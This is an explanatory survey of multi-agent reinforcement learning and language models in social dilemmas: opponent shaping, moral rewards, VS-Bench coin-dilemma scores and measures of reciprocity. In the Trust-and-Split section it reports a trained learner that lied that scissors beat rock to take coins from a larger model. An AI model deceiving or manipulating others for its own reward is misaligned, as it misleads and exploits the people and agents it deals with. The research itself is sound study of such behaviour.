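LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives the update

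Δθ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's reward changes when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction of agent 2's update. Their product pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn to act in agent 1's favour.

Suppose that all three probabilities in the small model start at one half. The naive term then raises u and v at the same rate, 1/8. Red loses 3/4 of a point for each unit increase in b. A higher v makes grabbing less profitable for Blue, and a higher u makes it more profitable, because Red is then more likely to grab even if Blue holds back. The extra term therefore adds 9η/16 to the rate for v and subtracts 9η/16 from the rate for u. If η is more than 2/9, v rises and u falls. Red learns to leave Blue's coins alone until Blue grabs, and then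 to grab back, purely because this raises Red's own score.

Real LOLA agents did much the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients, they averaged −1.06 a round and mostly played tit-for-tat. In the coin dilemma, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour when they had direct access to their partner's network parameters, but only about 60 per cent were when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves. By the formula in the previous section, that drop cuts the pair's combined score from 0.6 to 0.2 points per coin. The coin results come from the code with the tie-breaking bug described earlier, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

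In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent outscored a naive learner, averaging −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54. Two LOLA agents playing each other did better still, averaging −1.04 each, so both kinds of agent had reason to use LOLA.

### POLA and LOQA

LOLA becomes unreliable when agents use neural networks instead of simple tables of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the gradient, which measures change in a network's parameters rather than in its behaviour, even though many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. When they gave two networks identical policies but different parameters, a single LOLA update produced very different policies.

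Proximal LOLA (POLA) chooses the new policy that maximises the agent's return after the partner's update, minus a penalty for how much the agent's behaviour changes. It assumes the partner updates in the same way. Since every term depends only on behaviour, the ideal version gives the same result however a network represents a policy. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so the working version approximates it with many gradient steps and simulated games.

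On a three-by-three board, POLA agents collected a larger share of their own coins than LOLA agents and scored close to the cooperative maximum of a third of a point per step. Against a scripted partner that took the shortest path to every coin, POLA agents also defected and kept their losses near zero. LOLA agents in the same tests soon learned to always defect.

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the partner's updates. They assume that a partner is more likely to choose an action the more reward it expects from it:

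π₂(b|s) ≈ exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ exp(Q₂(s, b′)),

where Q₂(s, b) is the reward agent 2 can expect after taking action b in situation s, and the sum runs over all its available actions. Agent 1 can influence these values through its own behaviour. If it starts taking Blue's coins whenever Blue takes one of its own, Blue's expected reward from stealing falls, and so does the predicted chance that Blue will steal. The method favours changes that make profitable partner behaviour more likely in this way. It can't shape a partner whose actions don't follow expected reward, such as one that always defects by rule.

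Aghajohari and colleagues tested ten trained agents of each kind on the three-by-three board. LOQA agents paired with each other earned about 0.3 points each per step, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. LOQA agents earned −0.05 points per step against an agent that always defects, and POLA agents earned −0.03.

| Agent | Return against its own kind | Return against constant defection |
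|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.35 | About −0.18 (estimate) |
| Always defect | About 0 | About 0 |
| POLA | Close to 0.33 | −0.03 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The estimate in the first row comes from the per-coin payoffs, in which an exploited cooperator loses half as much as a mutual cooperator gains. By this estimate, LOQA agents lose a little more than a quarter as much as an unconditional cooperator would. Some loss is expected, since an agent that starts by cooperating has to lose something before it can tell what its partner is doing.

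Neither column is enough on its own to identify reciprocity. In self-play, two reciprocators and two unconditional cooperators behave identically, with own-colour rates of 100 per cent, because the reciprocators never have cause to retaliate. The return against a defector distinguishes reciprocators from unconditional cooperators. An agent that always defects also does well against a defector, but its own-colour rate in self-play stays near 50 per cent. An agent that passes both tests might still exploit a partner that never retaliates, so a test against an unconditional cooperator is worth adding.

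Both tests get harder to pass as the board grows. After a theft, an agent may need several steps to take a coin in return, and random exploration seldom finds those steps. Aghajohari and colleagues required agents to reach a minimum score in self-play and to lose no more than a set amount to an opponent that always defects. All three LOQA runs met this standard on boards up to six by six, and two of three did at seven by seven. No POLA run met it on any board larger than three by three. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because POLA kept its published settings at every size while LOQA used larger batches of games than it had on the small board.

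### Changing what the agents want

LOLA, POLA and LOQA leave each agent's reward unchanged. Another approach changes the reward so that an agent no longer gains by taking the other player's coin. Suppose an agent gives weight 1 − w to its own points and w to its partner's. Taking the partner's coin, which gives the agent 1 point and takes 2 from the partner, is then worth (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w. This is negative once w exceeds 1/3, so an ordinary learner with that reward will leave the coin alone.

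In *D3C* (2020), agents learn during training how much weight to give their own and others' rewards. They adjust these weights to reduce the loss that selfish play causes the group, which improved results in several social dilemmas. But a learned concern for others can leave an agent open to exploitation, as happened when Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperators met grabbers. A high rate of collecting own-colour coins under a changed reward is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity until the agent has also faced a defector.

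Badjatiya and colleagues (2021) instead added a status-quo loss, which trains an agent as though the current situation would repeat for several steps. One round of mutual cooperation then counts as several, which gives both agents a reason to keep cooperating. Zhao and colleagues report that the method produces cooperation, but that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its agents learn to defect after any round in which only one player cooperated. An agent following tit-for-tat would also defect after being exploited. The problem is that the exploiter defects again too, so a single defection can end cooperation for good, as it does under grim trigger.

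### Changing the partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate without changes to their rewards or learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game, on a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents, whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round were drawn at random. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

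Weis and colleagues trained agents against both fixed opponents and each other, without telling them whom they were facing. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, even under a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents defected against each other.

Weis and colleagues tested each step of their explanation separately. An agent that faces varied opponents has to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. An agent that adapts can be extorted, because a partner can reward it for accepting an unequal deal. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two such extorters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. The experiments used a matrix game, so they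 don't show whether the same pressure would work on a grid, where agents must also learn to find coins and recognise their colours.

### Language models trained on the dilemmas

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from human writing, which contains plenty of fairness and reciprocity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this influence survives when agents learn independently. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, rewarding each agent only for its own return. In every game, all the models ended at or near the payoff for mutual greed. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B, the models at first earned higher average rewards than greedy play gives, but lost this advantage during training. The games had ten rounds, but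 Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random.

In the paper's most demanding game, *Trust-and-Split*, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to the requests. Players average 50 each per round if they are honest and give all the coins to the winning hand, but 27.5 if both always ask for all ten. Models trained to maximize their own reward told the truth about their hands, then asked for all ten coins.

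To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which proves that LOLA and LOQA implicitly do the same thing by other means. An advantage is the amount by which a move turned out better than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to its advantage for the agent that made it, A¹ₜ. The new method replaces this with

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k}A¹ₖ,

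where A²ₜ is the move's advantage for the partner, the sum adds up the agent's own recent advantages, γ discounts older ones and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well, training reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the partner. This amounts to reciprocity without any explicit rule about cooperation.

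Average returns in *Trust-and-Split* show the same pattern as the coin tests:

| Training reward or method | Against its own kind | Against agents trained on their own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but did very badly against greedy ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against greedy agents. Their average score of 41.6 includes two of the eight training runs in which the agents became greedy. If those two runs each scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The trained agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1.

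Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish learners against frozen partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner came to cooperate, as the small coin model predicts for a naive learner whose partner already retaliates.

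### Moral rewards, and whether the training transfers

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded moral conduct directly. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent. The version they call deontological lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. A utilitarian version received the sum of both players' payoffs, and a selfish version received only its own payoff.

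The deontological model learned to avoid the forbidden move almost entirely, and the utilitarian model learned mutual cooperation. The selfish model learned to defect, which is surprising because its partner played tit-for-tat. Against that partner, constant defection earns 4 once and then 1 per round, while cooperation earns 3 every round. The model probably learned to defect because the reward for each move was that round's payoff, so training gave little weight to retaliation in the next round.

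Tennant and colleagues also tested the trained models on four other matrix games, with new labels for the moves. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected after its partner had defected. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner had done, even in a game where defection would have produced the larger combined payoff, so it had learned a habit of cooperating that carried over to new games, but not the principle of maximizing the combined payoff. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models could not adjust. All the test games used the same kind of payoff table as the training game, so success on them is weak evidence of a general moral disposition.

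Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on that game, so their results offer no evidence of transfer between games. The training settings they used for Qwen also failed on Olmo3 7B, where all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports much wider transfer. In its experiments, models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive settings with unrelated content. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' difficulty matched the model's ability. The two-player games may not have produced this transfer because a model can satisfy a reciprocity reward by copying its partner's last move, while in a group there is no single move to copy.

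Models can also become less cooperative through training that doesn't involve these games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at successive stages of their general training. In public goods games where each unit contributed returned 0.8 units to the giver, models trained only to predict text contributed about 60 per cent of the time. The rate was 43 per cent after training on example answers, and 42 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards. Nearly all of this fall came before any reinforcement learning, so a language model that defects may not have learned to do so by maximising a reward.

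## What do vision-language models do in the coin dilemma?

A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text, so it can play the coin dilemma by looking at the board, without training on the game. *VS-Bench*, by Xu and colleagues, tested fifteen such models this way. The 2025 preprint covered fourteen models and eight games. The final version, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, covers ten games, three of them mixed-motive.

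On each turn, the model receives an image of a five-by-five board and some text, and replies with a move. Each model plays ten games against a copy of itself. Of the fifteen models tested, six are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, six are commercial chat models, and three have openly available weights. None of the versions is newer than April 2025, so the scores are for models that their makers have since replaced.

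The benchmark's main measure is the normalised return, which is scaled so that random play scores 0 and a reference pair scores 100. In the coin dilemma, both reference players always walk towards coins of their own colour. Two skilled players who grab coins of either colour would score near zero, about the same as random players. Xu and colleagues average the normalised return with scores from card games and video games to measure decision-making overall, so selfish play lowers the overall score just as incompetent play does. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall average, 31.4, but scored slightly below zero in the coin dilemma.

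### Scores in the coin dilemma

| Players | Mean score per pair | Spread between games (±) | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cooperators | 27.9 | | 100 |
| People | About 10.5 | | 38.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
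| Random play | −0.2 | | 0 |
| o3 | −0.3 | 4.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.9 | 5.5 | −9.6 |

The other eight models averaged between −0.8 and 0.2 points. The scores appear to be totals for both players, since they are about twice those in the preprint for the same normalised returns. A pair's total is the number of coins the players took of their own colours minus the number they took of each other's. Two copies of UI-TARS, a ByteDance model built to operate computer screens, therefore took about nine more coins of their own colours than of each other's, while two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took about three more of each other's than of their own.

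Ten games is a small sample. If the spread is the standard deviation between games, GPT-4.1's average has a standard error of about 0.6 points and UI-TARS's about 1.3, so both averages are clearly positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of −2.9 has a standard error of 1.7, so it is weak evidence that the model preferred its partner's coins, and the model may have ignored colour.

The spread also helps to distinguish players who skilfully grab coins of either colour from players who never reach a coin. If a pair ignores colour, each coin is equally likely to add or subtract a point, so over N coins the total varies by about √N from game to game. A spread of 4.9 for o3 suggests about 24 coins a game, while 0.9 for Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro suggests less than one. The two models have almost the same score, but o3 collected many coins of both colours and Doubao hardly collected any. This estimate is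 reliable only for distinguishing many coins from few. For one of the later experiments, it gives 83 coins a game, about three times what the reference pair collects.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often each model picked up its own coins, which they call cooperation, and the other player's coins, which they call defection. These are counts rather than rates, so a model that is good at collecting coins can have high counts for both. The reasoning models generally did more of both than the chat models because they reached more coins. The researchers single out o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, for taking more of its partner's coins than its own, which fits its average of −1.5.

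### A mistake about GPT-4.1

The final version describes GPT-4.1 as defecting more often than it cooperated, and InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, as doing the opposite. The description of GPT-4.1 can't be right, because if two players take more of each other's coins than their own, their combined score must be negative, and GPT-4.1's was 4.8. The preprint's description is more trustworthy: GPT-4.1 cooperated more than it defected, and InternVL3 behaved similarly. A new set of games doesn't explain the change between versions, since GPT-4.1's normalised return is 17.8 in both.

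The correction matters because the preprint concludes more broadly that open models can match commercial reasoning models in some social dilemmas by behaving prosocially. Its example from the coin dilemma is InternVL3, which it contrasts with o4-mini. In the final results, InternVL3 leads o4-mini by 2.7 points. The preprint describes InternVL3's play as a win-win in which both agents get high returns, but its 1.2 points are only about 4 per cent of what the reference pair earns. GPT-4.1, a commercial chat model, scored higher than InternVL3, and UI-TARS, which Xu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, scored higher still. These results don't support a simple division between generous open models and selfish commercial ones.

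### How people did

As a human baseline, 26 college students played the same games in groups. Their normalised return in the coin dilemma was 38.1, closer to UI-TARS's score than to that of perfect cooperation. This was their lowest score in the three mixed-motive games. They scored 66.0 in the stag-hunt game and 81.7 in the game about where to meet, so they could evidently navigate a small grid.

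Some of the missing points in the coin dilemma were therefore probably lost because the students took each other's coins. If a pair of students collected as many coins as the reference pair, about 28 a game, a total of 10.5 would mean that 69 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. This figure is only illustrative, because the published human results include returns but not counts of coins by colour. It still suggests that 100 is a demanding standard for cooperation that people playing this game don't meet either.

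### Monster Hunt

*Monster Hunt* is a stag hunt on the same size of grid. A player earns 2 points for eating an apple. If the players meet the monster together, they defeat it and earn 5 each, but a player who meets it alone loses 2. Let q be the chance that the partner joins the hunt. Hunting earns 5q − 2(1 − q) points on average and an apple earns 2, so hunting is better only when q is above 4/7. Hunting therefore requires slightly more trust in the partner than it did in the first section's stag hunt.

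The reference pair goes to the middle square, waits for the monster, and earns a combined 176.2 points a game. Random players run into the monster separately and average −20.2.

| Players | Mean score per pair | Spread between games (±) | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.0 | 6.3 | Apples |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 11.7 | Apples |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 18.8 | 6.9 | Apples |
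| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.2 | 50.4 | Monster |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 13.6 | 22.3 | Monster |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 5.8 | 39.6 | Monster |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 10.9 | Apples |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | −4.8 | 16.1 | Monster |

The last column is based on Xu and colleagues' reading of their behaviour charts, which count apples, lone encounters and joint victories. All four models that leaned towards the monster scored lower than the three reasoning models that leaned towards apples. Both players had to be in the same place when the monster arrived, so being willing to hunt was not enough.

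Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, is the preprint's example of a prosocial hunter, but its average comes from games with very uneven scores. One game of about 170 points and nine of about 1 would produce roughly the mean and spread in the table. Since the best strategy is to stand still together, a weak model could also earn a high score by getting stuck in a lucky position. Counting joint victories doesn't show whether a model got stuck or decided to trust its partner.

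### Battle of the Colors

*Battle of the Colors* is the battle of the sexes on a grid, with a red block and a blue block in place of the opera and the boxing. Each player prefers the block of its own colour. The payoffs are the same as before, so each successful meeting earns the pair 3 points, and we can work out the number of meetings from the scores. The reference pair met about twenty times a game, and people about sixteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed about seven, and o3 and UI-TARS about three each. The other twelve models met less than once a game on average.

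Xu and colleagues say two Gemini entries are markedly willing to cooperate even when the other player gains more. One of them, Gemini 2.5 without thinking, averaged only 1.8 points, or about one meeting every two games. The description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking much better. It averaged 19.8 points, and the preprint names it as the only model to do well in this game, so the final text probably names the wrong entry.

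In self-play, one copy earns 2 and the other earns 1 at every meeting, so a model that meets its copy seven times has also accepted the smaller share seven times. The result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could settle on a block with its copy more often than the other models could, but not that it is generous. Testing how much it is willing to concede would require a partner that always insists on its own colour.

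### Telling the models to cooperate

A model can score low because it isn't trying to cooperate or because it plays badly. To see how much the models' goals mattered, Xu and colleagues gave three reasoning models persona prompts, which told them to play either for the common good or for themselves. In the coin dilemma, the cooperative prompt told them to "collect only coins of your own color", and the selfish prompt told them to collect coins of every colour.

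The column headings in the published table of results name the wrong games, *Hanabi*, *Breakthrough* and *Monster Hunt*. Its caption refers to the three mixed-motive games, and the numbers confirm this: a player can't score above 1 in *Breakthrough*, yet that column contains a 54.3. With the games corrected and the ordinary scores added, the mean scores per pair are:

| Game | Model | No persona | Cooperative | Selfish |
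|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin dilemma | o3 | −0.3 | 11.2 | −0.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.9 | 11.2 | −0.7 |
| | Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 0.0 | 9.9 | −3.5 |
| *Monster Hunt* | o3 | 27.0 | 54.3 | 27.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 51.0 | 26.6 |
| | Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 13.6 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| *Battle of the Colors* | o3 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 0.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| | Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

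In the coin dilemma, o3 scored about the same with no persona as it did when told to take everything. This fits the earlier estimate that it was collecting many coins regardless of colour. The cooperative prompt raised its score to 11.2, slightly above the human average, so o3 could cooperate much better than it did by default.

o3 still fell 16.7 points short of the reference pair. This gap could come entirely from poor execution, such as misreading the board or taking a roundabout path, or partly from o3 taking the wrong coins despite the instruction. The table gives only total scores, so we can't tell which. The simplest reading is that o3 followed the instruction, in which case about two-fifths of its original shortfall came from its goal and three-fifths from poor execution.

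Doubao's results complicate this division. With no persona it seems to have collected almost no coins, but with the cooperative prompt it earned 9.9 points, so it could evidently reach coins when clearly instructed to. The prompt gave it a plan as well as a motive, and a model without a plan may look incapable or indifferent.

The *Monster Hunt* prompt supplied even more of a plan, telling both players to go to the bottom-left corner and wait there for each other and the monster. A shared meeting place removes most of the coordination problem, so o3's score may have doubled because the prompt settled where the players would meet, rather than because o3 became more willing to hunt. Even with the plan, o3 scored less than a third as much as the reference pair. Doubao's average hardly changed, but its scores under the cooperative prompt varied widely between games, with a spread of 41.1.

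Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in *Battle of the Colors* when told to cooperate. The prompt told it to go to the block nearest to both players, and two copies may have judged distances differently or changed targets as they moved. The selfish prompt told each player to go only to its own colour, so the pair almost never met, which lowered both players' scores. The selfish prompt is therefore a poor proxy for self-interest in this game, because a player who cares only about its own points should still prefer 1 point to 0.

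### Reading the board and predicting the partner

Some of the models' difficulty is in reading the image. In *Monster Hunt*, when Xu and colleagues replaced the image with a written description of the board, the normalised return rose from 24.0 to 45.3 for o3 and from 21.5 to 50.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cooperative prompt had brought smaller gains, of about 14 and 15 points on the same scale. UI-TARS's return, however, fell from 24.8 to 12.6. They didn't repeat the comparison in the coin dilemma, so it is unknown how much of o3's shortfall there comes from poor vision.

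The final version also tests perception separately. For each of 400 boards, the model fills in a five-by-five grid with what it sees, and its score is the share of the 25 squares it gets right. The measure is lenient because most squares are empty. On a board with two players and two coins, a model that answered "empty" for every square would score 84 per cent, so a model can score well and still fail to locate the coin it needs.

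In another test, the model predicts the other player's next move. For the coin dilemma, Xu and colleagues took 400 situations from games between simple scripted players. Some players went only for coins of their own colour, others for the nearest coin, and a few moved at random. Guessing gets about 25 per cent right. In the preprint, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 63.5 per cent, o4-mini 62.8 and GPT-4.1 49.9, while Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro was barely above chance at 26.5.

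Even a model that understands its partner completely may be unable to get a perfect score, because there can be several equally short routes to a coin and only the step the player actually took counts as correct. Equally short routes also caused Lerer and Peysakhovich's strict version of grim trigger to fail.

Better prediction did not lead to more cooperation. o4-mini was much better than GPT-4.1 at anticipating the other player, but in self-play its score was negative, while GPT-4.1's was clearly positive. An agent that knows where its partner is heading can use that knowledge equally well to leave the partner's coin alone or to take it first.

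None of these tests shows whether a model would retaliate, because every mixed-motive score comes from self-play. UI-TARS could have scored 33.1 by reciprocating or by cooperating unconditionally. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that testing against varied opponents would give a fuller assessment.

### Three players

Xu and colleagues also ran a three-player coin dilemma with seven models. GPT-4.1 again had a positive average, 5.3, and Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro had 1.1. The other five models had negative averages: −1.1 for Llama 3.2, −2.1 for Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro, −3.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −4.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and −8.7 for o3. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether these scores are raw or normalised.

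A negative score means less with three players than with two, because three agents that ignore colour together lose an average of a third of a point per coin. If the scores are raw, three copies of o3 that collected 26 coins regardless of colour would score −8.7 on average, which is what o3 scored. GPT-4.1's lead is also less secure than in the two-player game, because the spread of its scores was 8.9, which is more than its average score.

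## How are an agent's choices sorted into types of behaviour?

An agent that cooperates in half its rounds may be responding to its partner's moves or choosing at random. Researchers' measures range from a single percentage, such as the cooperation rate, to a reading of the agent's written reasons. The more detailed measures can distinguish agents that look identical on the simpler ones.

### Counting cooperative moves

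The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative. The equivalent measure in the coin dilemma is the own-colour rate, which can be calculated from the coin counts in *VS-Bench*. The joint cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, so it also depends on timing. If two players each cooperate half the time, their joint rate is 50 per cent if they always make the same move, zero if they take turns cooperating, and about 25 per cent if they choose independently. A higher joint rate doesn't guarantee a higher score. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who take turns earn an average of 2.5 each per round, while players who always make the same move earn an average of 2.

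Neither rate shows whether the players respond to each other. For example, two tit-for-tat players who occasionally defect or cooperate by mistake have the same rates as two players who flip coins. After one mistaken defection, the tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a long game, all four combinations of moves come up equally often, so each player cooperates 50 per cent of the time and both cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds.

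### Reciprocation and forgiveness

An agent's reciprocation rate is how often it cooperates right after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates right after its partner defected. Each agent can then be plotted as a point on a chart, with reciprocation on the horizontal axis and forgiveness on the vertical. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) plots 25 language models this way.

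| Strategy | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Place on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | Top right |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | Bottom left |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | Bottom right |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | Centre |
| Do the opposite of the partner's last move | 0% | 100% | Top left |

An agent that ignores its partner falls on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, however often it cooperates. The further below the diagonal an agent falls, the more its cooperation depends on the partner's. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls this dependence the degree of reciprocity, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. An agent above the diagonal rewards defection, so a partner that notices this can profit by defecting.

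The same idea works in games with more than two actions. Tewolde and colleagues report how often a model chose each action after each action by its co-player, which gives a table of frequencies instead of two rates.

The partner must sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect for both the reciprocation and forgiveness rates to be measured. If it always cooperates, the forgiveness rate is undefined. Self-play can also make a fixed schedule look like reciprocation. Suppose two copies of a model cooperate in rounds one to five and defect in rounds six to ten, whatever happens. Each copy cooperates after four of its partner's five cooperative moves and after none of the four defections that are followed by another round, so it scores 80 per cent for reciprocation and zero for forgiveness. A scripted partner whose moves vary independently of the round number would show that the model ignores its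 partner's moves.

A low forgiveness rate is also easy to misread as a grudge. Affonso calls models "grudge-holders" if they reciprocate but forgive less than about 3 per cent of the time, by analogy with grim trigger. But exact tit-for-tat also has a forgiveness rate of zero, even though it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does.

### Adding the agent's own last move

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond differently when the partner returns to cooperation after a punishment. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know the agent's own last move as well as the partner's. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) gives the standard description of a strategy that remembers one round: four probabilities of cooperating, written p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's.

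| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 3) and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Two such players recover quickly if one defects by accident. Both defect in the next round, because the defector repeats a winning move and the other abandons a losing one, and then both switch back to cooperation. On the two-axis chart, this strategy can look the same as the coin-flipper. Against a partner that moves at random, it cooperates after half of the partner's cooperative moves and half of its defections, which puts it in the centre too.

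The choice of partner still affects which strategies can be told apart. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) matched GPT-4 with a scripted agent that defects once and then cooperates, which directly tests whether a model resumes cooperation. Tit-for-tat does so after one round of retaliation. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift both defect for the rest of the game, grim trigger as punishment and win-stay-lose-shift because defection keeps earning it a high payoff. The two differ only after mutual defection, which never occurs with this partner.

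Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, turn the four numbers into three contrasts:

Reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC)/2 − (p_CD + p_DD)/2
Persistence = (p_CC + p_CD)/2 − (p_DC + p_DD)/2
Matching = (p_CC + p_DD)/2 − (p_CD + p_DC)/2

Reciprocity measures the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next choice, persistence measures the effect of the agent's own last move, and matching measures the effect of whether those two moves were the same. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the others, and win-stay-lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others. Han and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of measuring reciprocity by the difference p_CD − p_DC. This difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, so an agent with a strong tendency to repeat its own moves can look hostile to cooperators even when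 it reciprocates their cooperation.

### Two records with the same cooperation rate

Two hypothetical agents each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against the same scripted partner. One plays tit-for-tat and the other flips a coin.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Reciprocator | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | D |
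| Coin-flipper | C | D | D | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

| Measure | Reciprocator | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Joint cooperation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Points | 23 | 23 |
| Reciprocation | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Forgiveness | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| p_CC | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| p_CD | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| p_DC | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| p_DD | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reciprocity contrast | 1.00 | 0.08 |

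The two agents have the same cooperation rate, joint rate and points, but their reciprocation and forgiveness rates distinguish them. Ten rounds are enough to rule out luck for the reciprocator, since an agent choosing by coin flip would copy its partner's last move all nine times in only one game in 512. But they are too few to estimate the four probabilities well, because each estimate rests on two or three moves. A reciprocator that forgave one defection in ten would quite often produce the same record.

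### Nice, retaliatory and forgiving

Axelrod explained the success of tit-for-tat by traits that can be checked without a full list of probabilities. A nice strategy is never the first to defect, a retaliatory one defects promptly after the other player does, and a forgiving one resumes cooperation once the other player does. Grim trigger is nice and retaliatory but not forgiving. Tit-for-tat is forgiving in Axelrod's sense, although its forgiveness rate is zero because it never cooperates right after the other player defects. Its return to cooperation is measured by p_DC, the probability that it cooperates after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated.

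Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, turned the traits into scores and applied them to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Niceness is 1 if the model was not the first to defect in a game and 0 otherwise. The retaliation score is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections that the model answered with an immediate defection. A defection is unprovoked if the other player cooperated in the previous round. The troublemaking score counts the model's own unprovoked defections, and the emulation score counts how often it copied the opponent's last move.

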